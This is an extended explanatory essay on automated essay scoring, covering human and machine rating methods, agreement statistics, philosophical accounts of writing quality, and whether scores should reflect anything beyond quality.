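# Should an automated essay score depend only on writing quality, and how can quality be separated from irrelevant features?

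## How essays are scored by people and by machines

Automated essay scoring uses a computer program to give an essay a score, usually one close to the score a trained human reader would give. *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* (Attali and Burstein, 2006) traces the idea to 1966, when Ellis Page reported that his program's scores were indistinguishable from those of human raters. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the TOEFL test of English, has used a program called e-rater since 1999, and Texas now uses computer scoring in its state school tests. England, however, does not allow an AI system to be the only marker of a student's exam, a rule restated in Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the exams regulator Ofqual.

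People read an essay score as a measure of how well the essay is written, whether a person or a machine assigns it. But the score can also depend on the essay's length, how confident it sounds, whether its author writes in a dialect, and whether it ends with a plea for a good mark. Whether any of these effects is a fault in the score depends partly on what the score is for and partly on how the effect arose.

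### Rubrics and the people who apply them

Human raters work from a rubric, a written description of what earns each score. With a holistic rubric, they give each essay one overall score. PERSUADE, a collection of about 26,000 argumentative essays by American school students, uses a lightly modified version of the holistic rubric for the SAT, a college admission test, with scores from 1 to 6. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (Ormerod, 2025) summarises the criteria. Essays that score 5 or 6 have a clear point of view, appropriate evidence, a coherent order of ideas, varied language and few errors. Essays that score 1 to 3 have a vague viewpoint, thin evidence, a disjointed structure, or errors that obscure the meaning. Essays that score 4, about 26% of the collection, fall between these two groups.

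An analytic rubric gives separate scores for separate traits. *Inside the Scorer* (Huang, Wang and Hsieh, 2026) describes the rubric for BESTEP, a Taiwanese test of academic English. Four of its six traits apply to the long essay: grammar, vocabulary, cohesion and the relevance of the argument. Separate scores can distinguish a fluent but empty essay from a clumsy but well-argued one, even when both have the same overall score.

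Testing organisations try to make raters interchangeable. *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues, 2024) recommends training raters with annotated sample essays, giving them a qualifying test before live scoring, and monitoring them afterwards. Monitoring can include having a second rater score a sample of the essays, or mixing in essays that already have an agreed score.

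Raters still disagree. The usual measure of how much is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which compares the disagreements between two sets of scores with those that chance would produce:

QWK = 1 − Σ(i − j)²O(i,j) / Σ(i − j)²E(i,j)

Here O(i,j) is the number of essays that got i from one rater and j from the other, and E(i,j) is the number expected if each rater gave the same scores but assigned them to essays at random. The gap between scores is squared, so a two-point gap counts four times as much as a one-point gap. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Ormerod reports 0.745 for the human raters of PERSUADE.

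English exam data give a more tangible figure. In *Marking consistency metrics an update*, the probability that a student receives the "definitive" grade, the one that follows from the senior examiners' marks, runs from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification down to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. Essays seem to be the main reason. Ofqual (2019) noted that the ranking of subjects by marker agreement is essentially a ranking by how much of the exam consists of essay-style questions. (The 0.52 does not mean that nearly half the grades are mistakes, since some answers have more than one legitimate mark and the metric recognises only one.)

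In *A study of hard-to-mark responses*, Morin, Black and colleagues investigated why examiners disagree. They had experienced examiners mark the same exam scripts, picked out answers on which the marks differed, and asked the examiners to explain the differences. They sorted the explanations into four categories. Two are errors, in which an examiner breaks the marking procedure or has a lapse of attention. The other two are uncertainties, which careful marking does not remove. Examiners may interpret the same passage differently ("inferential" uncertainty), or they may agree about what is on the page but differ over what counts as good ("definitional" uncertainty). Of 56 English answers, 46 showed definitional uncertainty and 35 inferential, with 28 showing both. Two showed lapses of attention. These answers were chosen because they were hard to mark, so the proportions are a poor guide to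 ordinary scripts.

Most of the definitional cases were uneven answers, good in one respect and weak in another, and the rubric did not say how to weigh the two. In some other cases, the examiners could not tell whether the quality of the writing included being believable. One student claimed that £500 would provide a small city with clean water, and another promised that Rod Stewart would appear at a school event.

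Some of the disagreement had less defensible causes. One examiner said you could look at two and a half sides of readable handwriting in paragraphs and guess a typical mark without reading a word. Others assumed that the marks for content and for spelling and punctuation had to fall in the same band, although senior examiners tell them otherwise in training. This resembles the halo effect, in which a general impression influences the scores for separate traits.

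### Three ways for a program to produce a score

The oldest kind of automated grader counts things in the text and combines the counts by regression, a statistical method for finding the weights that best predict one quantity from several others. Attali and Burstein set out the recipe for the second version of e-rater. The program first computes ten features:

- Four are error rates, for grammar, usage, mechanics and style. The program counts the errors of each type, adds one, divides by the number of words and takes the logarithm.
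- Two concern structure. Another program labels stretches of the essay as introduction, thesis, main point, support or conclusion. "Organization" is how far the result falls short of a five-paragraph template, and "development" is the average length of the labelled stretches.
- Two concern words in general: how rare they are, and how long.
- Two compare the essay's vocabulary with that of earlier essays on the same question at each score level.

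Each feature then goes onto a common scale. The program subtracts the feature's average m and divides by its standard deviation s, multiplies by a weight w, and adds up:

score = a + b × Σ w(x − m)/s

The constants a and b rescale the result so that the program's scores have the same average and spread as a human rater's. The weights can come from a regression on essays that people have already scored, or from experts who decide how much each feature should matter. In the regressions, organization and development usually got the largest weights, and the two topic-related features together got about 15%.

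None of the ten features measures good writing directly. Attali and Burstein adopt two terms from Page and his colleague Petersen: "trins" are the intrinsic qualities a reader cares about, such as fluency, and "proxes," now usually called proxies, are the measurable approximations a program uses in their place. The organization feature can detect that a passage looks like support for a main point, but not whether it supports anything. However, scoring with these features lets an expert see exactly why an essay got its score, and the same essay always gets the same score.

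The second kind of grader uses a language model instead of a list of features. A language model is a neural network that has learned the patterns of language from a very large body of text. To turn it into a grader, researchers fine-tune it, which means training it further on essays with human scores. Ormerod used ModernBERT, a model first trained to fill in missing words, and added a final layer with six outputs, one for each score from 1 to 6. The program splits an essay into tokens (words and pieces of words), the network turns them into long lists of numbers, and the final layer turns those into a strength for each score. The final layer starts out random. Training on 15,594 scored essays gradually adjusts the network so that the output for the human score grows stronger relative to the other five. A new essay gets the score with the strongest output.

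On 10,402 essays kept out of training, Ormerod's model reached a QWK of 0.86 with the human scores, well above the 0.745 between the human raters. A model can exceed the human figure without being a better judge than people are. Suppose each rater's score is a shared judgement plus independent quirks, and treat QWK as a correlation. A program that reproduced only the shared judgement would agree with any single rater at about √0.745, or 0.86. This is higher than the theoretical limit proposed by Attali and Burstein, who thought that no measure could agree with a rater better than another rater does. The shared judgement may also include errors that raters have in common, such as a bias toward long essays. Nobody chose what the network responds to, and as Williamson points out, people have to investigate afterwards whether it is relevant to the test.

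The third kind needs no scored essays. A user gives a general-purpose language model a prompt with instructions, the scale, often the rubric, and the essay, and the model generates text that includes a score. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested this on five models whose weights anyone can download. In their shortest prompt for holistic scoring, they told the model that it was an expert grader and then wrote, "Rate the essay on a holistic scale between 1 (minimum) and 6 (maximum)." With that prompt, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B from 2024, reached a QWK of 0.53 on about 25,000 school essays. Adding the full rubric raised it to 0.60.

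For analytic scoring, the extra detail made results worse. On essays by learners of English, scored on six traits, the same model averaged 0.32 when the prompt only named the traits and 0.24 when it described them. Its grammar scores were also about one point below the human scores on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so 0.60 should not be taken as the method's upper limit.

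Fine-tuning has done better than prompting in direct comparisons so far, although these involve old models. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) cites Wang and Gayed, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on TOEFL essays from a set of only 480 and reached 0.78, well ahead of the more capable GPT-4 with a prompt alone. Prompted models can also give the same essay different scores on different runs, depending on their settings. Good results in one setting may not carry over to another. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement was specific to the model, the prompt and the institution.

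When a language model returns separate scores for grammar and vocabulary, the same process may produce both. Huang and colleagues tested something close to this in 25 fairly small models without fine-tuning. They made copies of good answers with one trait spoiled, such as grammar, and compared the network's internal activity for the two versions. This gave them a "direction" for each trait, and they measured how the score changed when they shifted the activity along it. If the traits had separate controls, shifting along the grammar direction should help an essay with bad grammar much more than shifting along the vocabulary direction, but the advantage was about 2% of the effect. The traits seem to share one main control, which the researchers think may mirror the halo effect in human ratings. The Duolingo English Test works around this problem by letting a language model's rating affect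 the overall score only through one part-score.

Reward models score machine-written text much as automated essay scorers score essays. They take a passage and return a number, and developers then train another language model to write passages that get higher numbers.

### What the score is meant to measure

In testing theory, the construct is the attribute that a score is meant to measure. In an English exam it might be the quality of a student's writing, as that exam defines it, and in a biology exam it is knowledge of biology.

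Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct, which is what the test is meant to measure. An example is when two students know the same biology but one loses marks for clumsy English. The biology examiners in the study by Morin and colleagues worried about this. In the English exam, the same clumsiness would be part of what the score is meant to reflect.

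Construct underrepresentation occurs when a score fails to reflect important parts of the construct. For example, a writing test that scored only spelling and grammar would give the same score to a well-argued essay and an empty one if their sentences were equally free of errors. Both faults weaken a score's validity, which is roughly the degree to which evidence and theory support reading it as a measure of its construct (theorists dispute the exact meaning).

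### One essay in six versions

Imagine a student essay on whether schools should ban phones. The student is in favour, and gives three reasons: phones distract people in lessons, they make bullying easier, and they stop students from talking to each other at lunch. The position is clear and the order sensible, but the evidence is mostly anecdote. A trained rater gives it 4 out of 6. Now take six versions of it:

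1. The original. A typical sentence runs: "Phones probably distract most students, and a ban might help them concentrate."
2. The paragraph on distraction appears a second time, word for word, just before the conclusion.
3. Every hedge is gone. The sentence is now: "Phones distract students, and a ban will help them concentrate."
4. The essay is unchanged, but under it stands a note to the grader. The student has worked very hard, needs a high mark for a scholarship, and hopes the grader will be generous.
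5. The points and their order are the same, but the English is informal: "Phones probably mess with most kids' focus, and a ban might help them lock in."
6. There is a new paragraph. Some parents want to be able to reach their child in an emergency, the student writes, but the school office can pass on a message within minutes.

It is not obvious which versions should get a score other than 4. Only in the sixth has the student done any more thinking, which could justify a different score, but that version is also longer than the original, so a grader could raise its score for the wrong reason. The second version is longer too, but it is also badly organised now, and organisation is in the rubric. The third makes stronger claims than the original based on the same anecdotes, so more than its tone has changed. Whether the fifth is worse may depend on whether the task called for formal English.

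## What writing quality is

A 4 out of 6 for the phone essay could describe how good the text is, how well its author can write, or how the essay affects its readers. These are easy to confuse because they usually go together, but one can be high while another is low.

The merit of an essay can differ from both the ability of its writer and its effect on readers. A strong writer with a fever may hand in a poor essay that understates their ability. Readers may also have their own reasons for liking a text. Teachers who already want a phone ban could love a thin essay in favour of it and be unmoved by a careful essay against it. An essay's effect may not reflect the writer's ability either. The best writer in a class might have to argue for a longer school day and convince nobody, while the weakest writer describes a car accident and makes half the class cry.

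Most writing tests are meant to measure ability. A college, for example, wants to know how well an applicant will write next year, not just how good one essay is. Scorers have to infer this from the text, and people have long disputed what the resulting score measures. Huddleston (1952), in *Measurement of Writing Ability at the College-Entrance Level*, concluded that measurable "ability to write" is no more than verbal ability. She could not show with her methods that essay questions, objective questions or paragraph-revision exercises measured anything else. Even if she was right, her conclusion is about people's ability and does not settle what makes one text better than another.

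### Good as what?

In *Good and Evil*, the philosopher Peter Geach divided adjectives into two sorts. "This is a red book" splits into "this is a book" and "this is red". "This is a big flea" does not split that way, because a flea is an animal, and it would follow that a big flea is a big animal. Geach grouped "good" with "big". If one person sees that a distant object is red, and a sharp-sighted but colour-blind friend sees that it is a car, they can work out that it is a red car. They could not learn that it is a good car by combining "it is good" with "it is a car". Geach concluded that something can only be good as a particular kind of thing, not simply good.

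This does not make "good" vague or a matter of taste. Geach compared it to "the square of". You can't square every number by multiplying it by the same number, but each number has a definite square. Similarly, once you know what a kind of thing is for, you know what a good one would be like. Someone who doesn't know what hygrometers are for doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means.

Geach thought that "thing" and "event" were too empty to supply a standard of goodness. "Essay" is almost as empty, so the task has to supply the rest of the standard. The phone essay is a 4 as an argument. It would fail as a summary of someone else's article on phone bans, however sensible its order, because a summary shouldn't give the student's own opinion. The sixth version, with its paragraph on emergencies, is probably the best as a letter to a head teacher, since the head will hear from worried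 parents first. The fifth version, which says that a ban might help kids "lock in", could be better than the original as a post for classmates. For some tests, sophisticated prose is irrelevant.

Some philosophers object that "bad" also has a use that Geach left out, since one can think a nuclear missile a bad thing without thinking it a bad missile. That seems right, but it matters little for scoring essays. A fluent, well-ordered essay in defence of something vile may be a bad thing to have in the world, but a rater can still ask whether it is a good argumentative essay. The bigger difficulty is that everyone agrees what a knife is for, while a school essay has two purposes. It is supposed to persuade an imaginary reader and also to show a real teacher what the student can do, and these can conflict. On Geach's account the standard depends on what the task is for, and somebody has to decide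 that before raters start work.

### Two texts with the same words

Must two essays with exactly the same words be equally good? A related principle is that if one thing is better than another, something else about them must also differ. Roberts observes in *Why Believe in Normative Supervenience?* that many philosophers regard this as a truism. R. M. Hare, in a 1952 passage quoted in *Non-factualism and Evaluative Supervenience*, illustrated it by contrasting "good" with "signed". We can say that two pictures are alike in every respect except that one is signed, but we cannot sensibly say that they are alike in every respect except that one is good.

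But "every respect" includes who painted the pictures and when. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a perfect forgery of an El Greco, which has the same arrangement of colours and shapes as the original but a different history, and calls it controversial whether the forgery is just as beautiful. So Hare's principle does not show that essays with the same words are equally good unless we also assume that nothing outside the words matters.

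Jorge Luis Borges's *Pierre Menard, Author of Don Quixote* is the best-known story against that premise. Menard, a French author of the early twentieth century, sets out to write, as himself and without copying, pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. He manages two chapters and part of a third. The narrator finds Menard's text "almost infinitely richer" than the identical original. He quotes a sentence that appears in both and calls history the mother of truth. He considers it mere rhetorical praise from Cervantes but an astounding idea from Menard, a contemporary of the philosopher William James, because he takes Menard to mean that history is where truth comes from. He also finds the styles different, since Cervantes handles the Spanish of his day with ease and Menard's archaisms are a little affected.

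Borges is at least half joking, and the narrator is a devoted friend of Menard's, but philosophers have taken the case seriously. *Hugh Kenner and the Origin of the Work of Art* sets out two opposed readings. Nelson Goodman and Catherine Elgin hold that a text is its letters, spaces and punctuation, so Menard has only found a new interpretation of what Cervantes wrote. On this view, monkeys at typewriters could write a text. The critic Hugh Kenner and the philosopher David Lewis hold that a work belongs to the act that produced it. For Lewis, a fiction is a story told by someone on a particular occasion, so Menard's is a different fiction from Cervantes's.

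Davies (1991), in *Works, Texts, and Contexts*, gives a more realistic example in which several poets write short poems at the same time and two of the poems turn out to have the same words. Davies counts these as two works, but counts only one when a single poet types at a keyboard connected to two printers. Goodman and Elgin's account cannot distinguish the two cases.

Two works could still be equally good. *Works and their histories* (Currie, 1998) considers the idea that some qualities hold only relative to the context of composition, as velocity holds only relative to a frame of reference. The same text could then be original in one context and derivative in another without contradiction. Currie worries that this seems ad hoc unless someone can give a principled account of which qualities are relative. For school essays, we can make a rough division. A missing verb or a repeated paragraph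 is there whoever wrote the essay, whereas originality depends on what the writer had read, and relevance depends on the question.

Now take a student who learns a model answer about phone bans by heart and writes it out in the exam. Unlike Menard she is copying, so she has not found and arranged the words, which was the part that interested Kenner. The position is as clear as it was in the model answer and the paragraphs come in the same order. If the model deserved a 5 as a piece of writing, it is hard to see why the copy does not. What has gone is nearly all the evidence that she can write. Some merit has gone too if the task asked for original ideas, and more if the question was about primary schools and the model answer was about teenagers. (Whether she should lose marks simply because she is not the author is a further question, about what scores ought to depend on.)

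A program that receives only the words cannot distinguish her essay from the original, so it will give both the same score, apart from random variation. The score can reflect the parts of quality that depend on context only if the instructions supply that context.

### The verdict of good critics

Perhaps writing quality is whatever good judges say it is. David Hume gave the classic version of this view in the eighteenth century, in *Of the Standard of Taste*. He began by observing that everyone praises elegance and simplicity in writing and condemns affectation, but critics mean different things by these words when they discuss particular works. Similarly, raters can agree that an essay should use "appropriate evidence" and then disagree about whether an anecdote qualifies.

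Hume believed that beauty is a feeling that a text causes in a reader, not something in the text. Yet he thought it absurd to rank John Ogilby, a minor poet, with Milton, so he needed a way for one feeling to count for more than another. His standard was the "joint verdict" of critics who have good sense, delicacy, practice, wide comparison and freedom from prejudice. Freedom from prejudice includes judging from the position of the author's intended audience. Good sense includes keeping the work's purpose in view, since eloquence aims to persuade, history to instruct and poetry to please. Hume is close to Geach on that point.

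Hume used "delicacy" to mean the power to detect small ingredients in a mixture, and he illustrated it with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine. Both think it is good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The others laugh at them until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

The usual complaint about Hume's account is that it is circular, because it defines the best works as those that true critics endorse and true critics as those who endorse the best works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* reports that earlier commentators tended to read Hume this way, and that more recent ones mostly follow Peter Kivy, who answered in 1967 that the five qualities let us identify true critics without first knowing which works are good. But deciding whether a critic's responses are delicate enough,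 or whether she has made the right comparisons, seems to raise new questions of value, so the circle becomes a regress.

Hume anticipated some of this. He replied that whether a person has good sense and is free from prejudice is a question of fact, which people can argue about as they argue about other facts. I find this persuasive for practice and prejudice, because a person's history contains evidence of them, but less so for good sense.

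Essay scoring is circular in a more direct way, because raters often qualify by matching the scores that earlier raters agreed on for sample essays. The story of the key on the thong suggests a partial solution. We could give a would-be rater the second version of the phone essay, in which one paragraph appears twice, and see whether she notices the repetition. This test doesn't require anyone to judge the essay's quality first, but it can't show how many marks to deduct for the repetition.

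Hume also allowed for differences that no standard can settle. A reader may love Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and perhaps Tacitus at fifty. One reader minds every blemish, while another forgives twenty absurdities for one moving passage. Hume called such preferences innocent and unavoidable, and thought them too small to erase the main boundaries between good and bad writing.

### One attribute or a bundle

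One can measure how small they are. Diederich, French and Carlton (1961), in *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability*, gave 300 papers by first-year college students of widely varying ability to 53 distinguished readers. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers, and business executives. The researchers deliberately left the grading uncontrolled to see the differences of opinion that training would have hidden.

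The 53 readers could choose from nine grades, and 94% of the papers received at least seven of them. No paper received fewer than five. With that many readers, a few unusual ones are enough to spread a paper's grades across the scale, so the median correlation between two readers is a better measure of agreement. It was 0.31, which is still low, since 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relation. More than half of the variation in grades was random or peculiar to one reader.

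Averages behave much better. If every pair of readers correlated at 0.31, the standard formula for the reliability of an average of k readers would be

0.31k / (1 + 0.31(k − 1))

which comes to 0.69 for five readers and 0.96 for all 53. So a joint verdict can be very stable even when the individual verdicts are all over the place. This helps Hume less than it seems to. It means that another panel of the same sort would put the papers in much the same order, and a panel with different priorities might not.

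Diederich and colleagues looked for those priorities using factor analysis, which here finds groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together. They found substantial agreement on general merit, as well as five "schools of thought". The qualities these schools valued are usually labelled ideas, form, flavour (roughly, style and personality), mechanics and wording. The schools do not seem to have simply reflected the readers' professions, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another.

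An earlier ETS study seems to give more support to the idea that writing quality is a single attribute. Torgerson and Green (1950), in *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers*, compared 20 readers on 38 essays and found one large general factor, plus three weak groupings that may have been due to chance. But a general factor does not show that the readers were all judging the same thing. Students who organise well tend to spell well too, so a reader who cares about organisation will often rank essays much as one who cares about spelling does. The two readers disagree about uneven essays, such as well-organised ones with poor spelling, and these are the ones that examiners find hard to mark.

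Readers respond to many things when they judge writing. *What We Really Value*, a study of how writing teachers at one university judged student work, lists 89 kinds of criteria, of which 46 concerned the text, 22 concerned its context and 21 were other influences on the decision. These criteria probably don't matter equally. For *Perceptions of Writing Skills*, researchers had readers rate 20 characteristics of essays that had already been scored holistically for a College Board test in December 1979. Organisation, transitions, supporting evidence and originality of ideas explained the original scores better than sentence structure or vocabulary did.

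If quality is a bundle of traits, the ranking of two essays can depend on how the traits are weighted. Suppose one essay gets 5 for ideas and 2 for mechanics, and another gets 3 for ideas and 5 for mechanics. With 70% of the weight on ideas, the first wins by 4.1 to 3.6. With 70% on mechanics, the second wins by 4.4 to 2.9. Neither ranking is mistaken. However, an essay that is better on every trait wins under any weights, which is presumably why nobody hesitates to rank Milton above Ogilby. "Quality" therefore seems to name a bundle of traits that is enough to rank some pairs of essays, while the ranking of others depends on weights set by the purpose of the task or by whoever writes the rubric.

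### When language models outscore students

A small Korean study shows how much can depend on those weights. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) analysed the scores that three undergraduates in Korean language and literature gave to 30 argumentative essays. School students wrote six of the essays. Four language models (GPT-4o, Solar, Qwen2 and Llama 3.1, all well behind current models) wrote the other 24 and were told to write at elementary, middle or high school level.

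The readers had first guessed the source of a different set of essays. After learning the answers, they helped build a rubric with 16 criteria and 100 points: 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. They then scored the 30 new essays without being told who or what had written each one, but recorded a guess every time. So the scores may partly reflect what the readers believed about the source.

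The models averaged 71.79 and the students 53.44. In 47 of the 48 comparisons between a model's essay and a student's at the same school level, the model's scored higher. The gap of 18.35 points breaks down unevenly:

| Criterion (maximum points) | Students | Models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and standard usage (10) | 5.28 | 10.00 | +4.72 |
| Register suited to the genre (5) | 1.39 | 4.86 | +3.47 |
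| Paragraph completeness (5) | 2.11 | 4.58 | +2.47 |
| Sufficient evidence (5) | 1.89 | 3.94 | +2.06 |
| Natural Korean phrasing (5) | 3.89 | 2.71 | −1.18 |
| Creative content (10) | 4.44 | 1.39 | −3.06 |

Spelling and register account for 44.7% of the models' lead. Every reader gave every model essay full marks for spelling, which required only that errors stay below 1% of the words. The rubric also gave half its points to expression, whereas the official Korean framework it adapted gives 10 out of 45. Without the spelling and register criteria, the models would still lead by about 10 points out of 85, and they scored higher on every content criterion except creativity.

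The readers agreed well on the total scores but poorly on the qualities in which students did best. On an agreement index where 1 is perfect, the average of the three readers reached 0.82 for the total, 0.41 for creative content and 0.23 for natural phrasing. One reader thought that every model wrote more natural Korean than the students, and another thought the reverse. Creative content was also close to a yes-or-no judgement worth 10 points. The scores are therefore weak evidence that the students were more creative, and two student essays at each school level are too few to conclude much about students in general.

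Geach's point about the big flea applies here too, since a good essay for a ten-year-old need not be good by adult standards. The readers used the same rubric for all three levels, and the students' average rose from 42.5 in elementary school to 64 in high school. The models' average was already 67.25 at elementary level. If a model was told to write like a ten-year-old and produced something more polished, it may have done that task worse while scoring higher.

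### Does an essay have to be true?

The Korean rubric allotted 15 points for evidence that was appropriate, sufficient and deep, but none of its 16 criteria covered whether the evidence was true. An essay with an invented survey could get all 15 points, unless a reader noticed the survey was invented and judged it inappropriate.

Truth is one thing and support is another. "Phones make bullying easier, so schools should ban them" has a gap that a rater can see without knowing anything about bullying, since the bullying might happen at home in the evening. "Bullying fell by half when the school down the road banned phones" supports the conclusion fairly well if it is true, and nothing on the page shows whether it is. (Logicians call an argument sound when its premises are true and its conclusion follows from them, so soundness needs both.)

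The quality of an argumentative essay surely depends in part on how well it supports its claims, since the purpose of such an essay seems to be to give reasons. Hume went further, holding that every composition, even a poem, is a chain of propositions and reasonings, and that a critic without good sense will miss the beauties of design and reasoning.

The case for counting truth as part of writing quality is more mixed. There are decent reasons for a test to tell its raters to ignore factual errors. Students in an exam cannot look anything up. Raters know different things, so the penalty for an error would depend on who read the essay. And if the test is meant to measure writing, marks for knowing the facts seem to reward something else. Hume wrote that speculative errors detract little from the value of a work, but he was referring to the beliefs of a whole age, such as pagan theology, and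 not to figures that the author made up. He also held that the purpose of history is to instruct, and a false history does that badly.

Telling raters to ignore factual errors puts honest students at a disadvantage. If one student has only an anecdote and says so, and another invents a statistic, raters must treat the invented statistic as better evidence. Raters may also find the instruction hard to follow, because an unbelievable claim makes an essay less persuasive even when they are told to ignore it. The English examiners had this problem when they could not decide how to treat a claim that £500 would provide clean water for a whole city. It might be more sensible to overlook errors that don't affect the argument, such as the wrong year for a law, and count those that the argument depends on or that an ordinary reader would notice. Some differences in raters' knowledge would still affect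 scores, but fewer than if raters counted every error.

If truth does count toward quality, two essays with identical wording can differ in quality. Students at two different schools could each write that bullying at their school fell by half after a ban, and the sentence could be true of one school and false of the other. No grader, human or machine, could tell which essay was better without checking facts outside the text.

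## Whether a score should depend on quality alone

People who agree about how good an essay is can still disagree about what score it should get. In the fourth version of the phone essay, a note to the grader explains that the student has worked very hard and needs a high mark for a scholarship. Most people would probably object if the note turned a 4 into a 5. Their objection might run like this:

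1. People read an essay score as a report on how good the essay is.
2. A report should vary only with the thing it reports.
3. When something else changes the score, it misleads the people who rely on it and treats some writers unfairly.
4. So the score should depend on the quality of the essay and nothing else.

The philosopher Daryl Close defended a view like this in "Fair Grades" (2009), a much-discussed article about course grades. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Passing Judgement*, Close thinks the only legitimate purpose of grades is to inform parents, employers and other outsiders about a student's academic performance. Attendance and effort may help a student do better work, but in his view a teacher should grade only the work. The Teaching Professor's *More on Fair Grades* adds his point that a transcript doesn't show whether punctuality counted toward a grade, so its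 readers have to make decisions without knowing what the grade measures. Close also thinks it is unjust to encourage attendance by lowering the grade of an absentee who does excellent work, which he compares to "punishing the innocent for the greater good."

Close also wants grading to be impartial and consistent, but these requirements rule out less than one might expect. In *Impartial Grading Revisited*, Burkholder (2015) argues against Close that they don't rule out grading on a curve or dropping a student's lowest grade, although other conditions on fair grading do. Similarly, a program that added a point to every essay containing "moreover" would be consistent. To explain what is wrong with it, one has to say that the word is irrelevant to what the score is meant to measure.

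### Scores as motivation

Some teachers deny that a score is only a report. The philosopher John Immerwahr wrote "The Case for Motivational Grading" (2011), and slides from his workshop for philosophy teachers (Immerwahr 2010) outline the arguments on each side. Students have many competing responsibilities, and a grade holds them to account for work they might otherwise put off. Grades can also encourage activities that help people learn, such as group work and class discussion. The education writer Alfie Kohn objects that people lose interest in whatever they are rewarded for doing. The slides include a reply from Linda Nilson, who also writes on teaching and asks whether getting paid makes teaching less appealing to teachers.

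Many schoolteachers seem to share Immerwahr's concern. TNTP's *A Thousand Teachers Were Asked About ‘Equitable’ Grading. Most Didn’t Like It* describes a survey of nearly 1,000 American teachers, about half of whom had seen policies that separate behaviour, such as handing in work late, from mastery of the subject. Most said the approach hurt students' engagement. This is only their impression, but they are in a good position to notice such a change.

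In *Designing the Grade as a Target to Strive For* (Blog of the APA, 2024), Ronni Gura Sadovsky compares grades to points in a game, which players pursue for the sake of something else, such as fun. With an ordinary rubric, she says, students can earn decent marks by raising a feeble objection to their own thesis and then refuting it. So she gives an essay a zero unless it succeeds in several respects at once, and students who fall short try again. Sadovsky admits that the zero is inaccurate, since the failed essay surely shows some skill. But she says course grades must not grossly mislead the people who read transcripts, which rules out an automatic A for anyone whose philosophy video goes viral.

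A temporary zero that only the student sees misleads nobody if the student knows what it means. C. Thi Nguyen's *Teacher, Bureaucrat, Cop* describes a harder case. Dennis and Kate both get a B on their first papers, and the teacher then realises Dennis deserved a B−. Both improve a little on their second papers, so Kate now deserves a B+ and Dennis a B. If Dennis gets the B, he will think he hasn't improved. Nguyen's own instructor thought that in many circumstances the teacher should give him a B+, because showing students that they have improved often matters more than strict fairness.

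The teacher could instead give Dennis a B and explain the earlier mistake, or at least write that the new paper is better. Cahn (2025), in *A Question about Grading*, argues for separating messages in this way. His elementary school gave one grade for mastery and another for effort. He also quotes a student who got a B+ with the remark "But I liked your paper anyway" and was grateful that her professor had distinguished the two. But students may not work very hard for a remark, and a separate effort grade motivates them only if they or somebody else cares about it.

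Teachers often grade on more than quality. Brookhart and colleagues (2016) reviewed a century of research and concluded that grades seem to reflect a mixture of cognitive and non-cognitive factors that teachers value. This doesn't show that teachers are right to mix them, but it weakens the claim that everyone reads a grade as a report on quality. The philosopher Jennifer McCrickerd suggests that people looking at a grade may also want to know how the student applied herself and whether she took on difficult tasks.

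Even so, a reader who knows how a score combines quality and other features can't recover the separate parts from it. Suppose a school announces that essay scores are 80% quality and 20% effort, both out of 6. An essay with 4 for each gets a 4, and so does an essay with 3.5 for quality and 6 for effort. Someone looking for a good writer or a hard worker can't tell the two essays apart by their scores. Separate scores for quality and effort would serve both readers better.

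Motivational grading therefore makes the most sense inside a course, where the teacher and student both understand the score. But standardised test scores go to strangers, and the raters usually know nothing about the writer's effort except what the writer claims.

### Measuring an essay and predicting its writer

*Passing Judgement* compares two imaginary philosophy students. Fortunate, the daughter of a philosophy professor, rarely comes to class but writes excellent essays all term. Diligent finds the subject bewildering, but he attends every class, sets up a study group and improves until his essays are as good as hers. Based on the whole term's work, she has earned an A and he a B. But an employer who wants to know what to expect from each might have reason to prefer Diligent.

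If we only had to score their final essays, there would be no dilemma, because the essays are equally good and on Close's view should get the same score. The dilemma arises because people use grades both to report past work and to predict future work, and facts that are irrelevant to the report can improve the prediction. Similarly, knowing the month helps a forecaster predict the temperature, but it should not affect a thermometer's reading.

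A college can collect other facts about an applicant and combine them with the essay score. If the score already reflected those facts, the college might count them twice. So it seems sensible for the score to measure only writing quality and to leave predictions about the applicant to the college.

However, measurement involves some prediction too, because scores contain error. Suppose that the "true score" of an essay is the average it would get from endless independent scorings. The statistician Truman Kelley gave a formula for estimating it from a single score:

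estimated true score = r × observed score + (1 − r) × group average

Here r is the reliability of the scores, the proportion of their variation that comes from real differences between essays. Take a reliability of 0.7 and two essays that a rater reads as a 4, one from a school that averages 3 and the other from a school that averages 4:

- 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 3 = 3.7
- 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.0

Wainer (2000) illustrates the same effect with a diagram of two groups, and Wainer and Brown (2006), in *Three Statistical Paradoxes in the Interpretation of Group Differences*, call it Kelley's paradox. The reasoning is sound, because at the first school more essays deserve a 3 than a 5. So an essay there that gets a 4 is more likely to be a lucky 3 than an unlucky 5. At the second school, the two are about equally likely.

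Kelley's estimates are more accurate than the raw scores. If scores within each school have a variance of 1, the average squared error is 0.3 for the raw scores and 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21, for Kelley's estimates. In the debate over selection tests, some argue that it is unethical to knowingly ignore information that would improve a prediction, even when that information is a person's race or sex. By that standard, a testing organisation would be wrong to report both essays as a 4.

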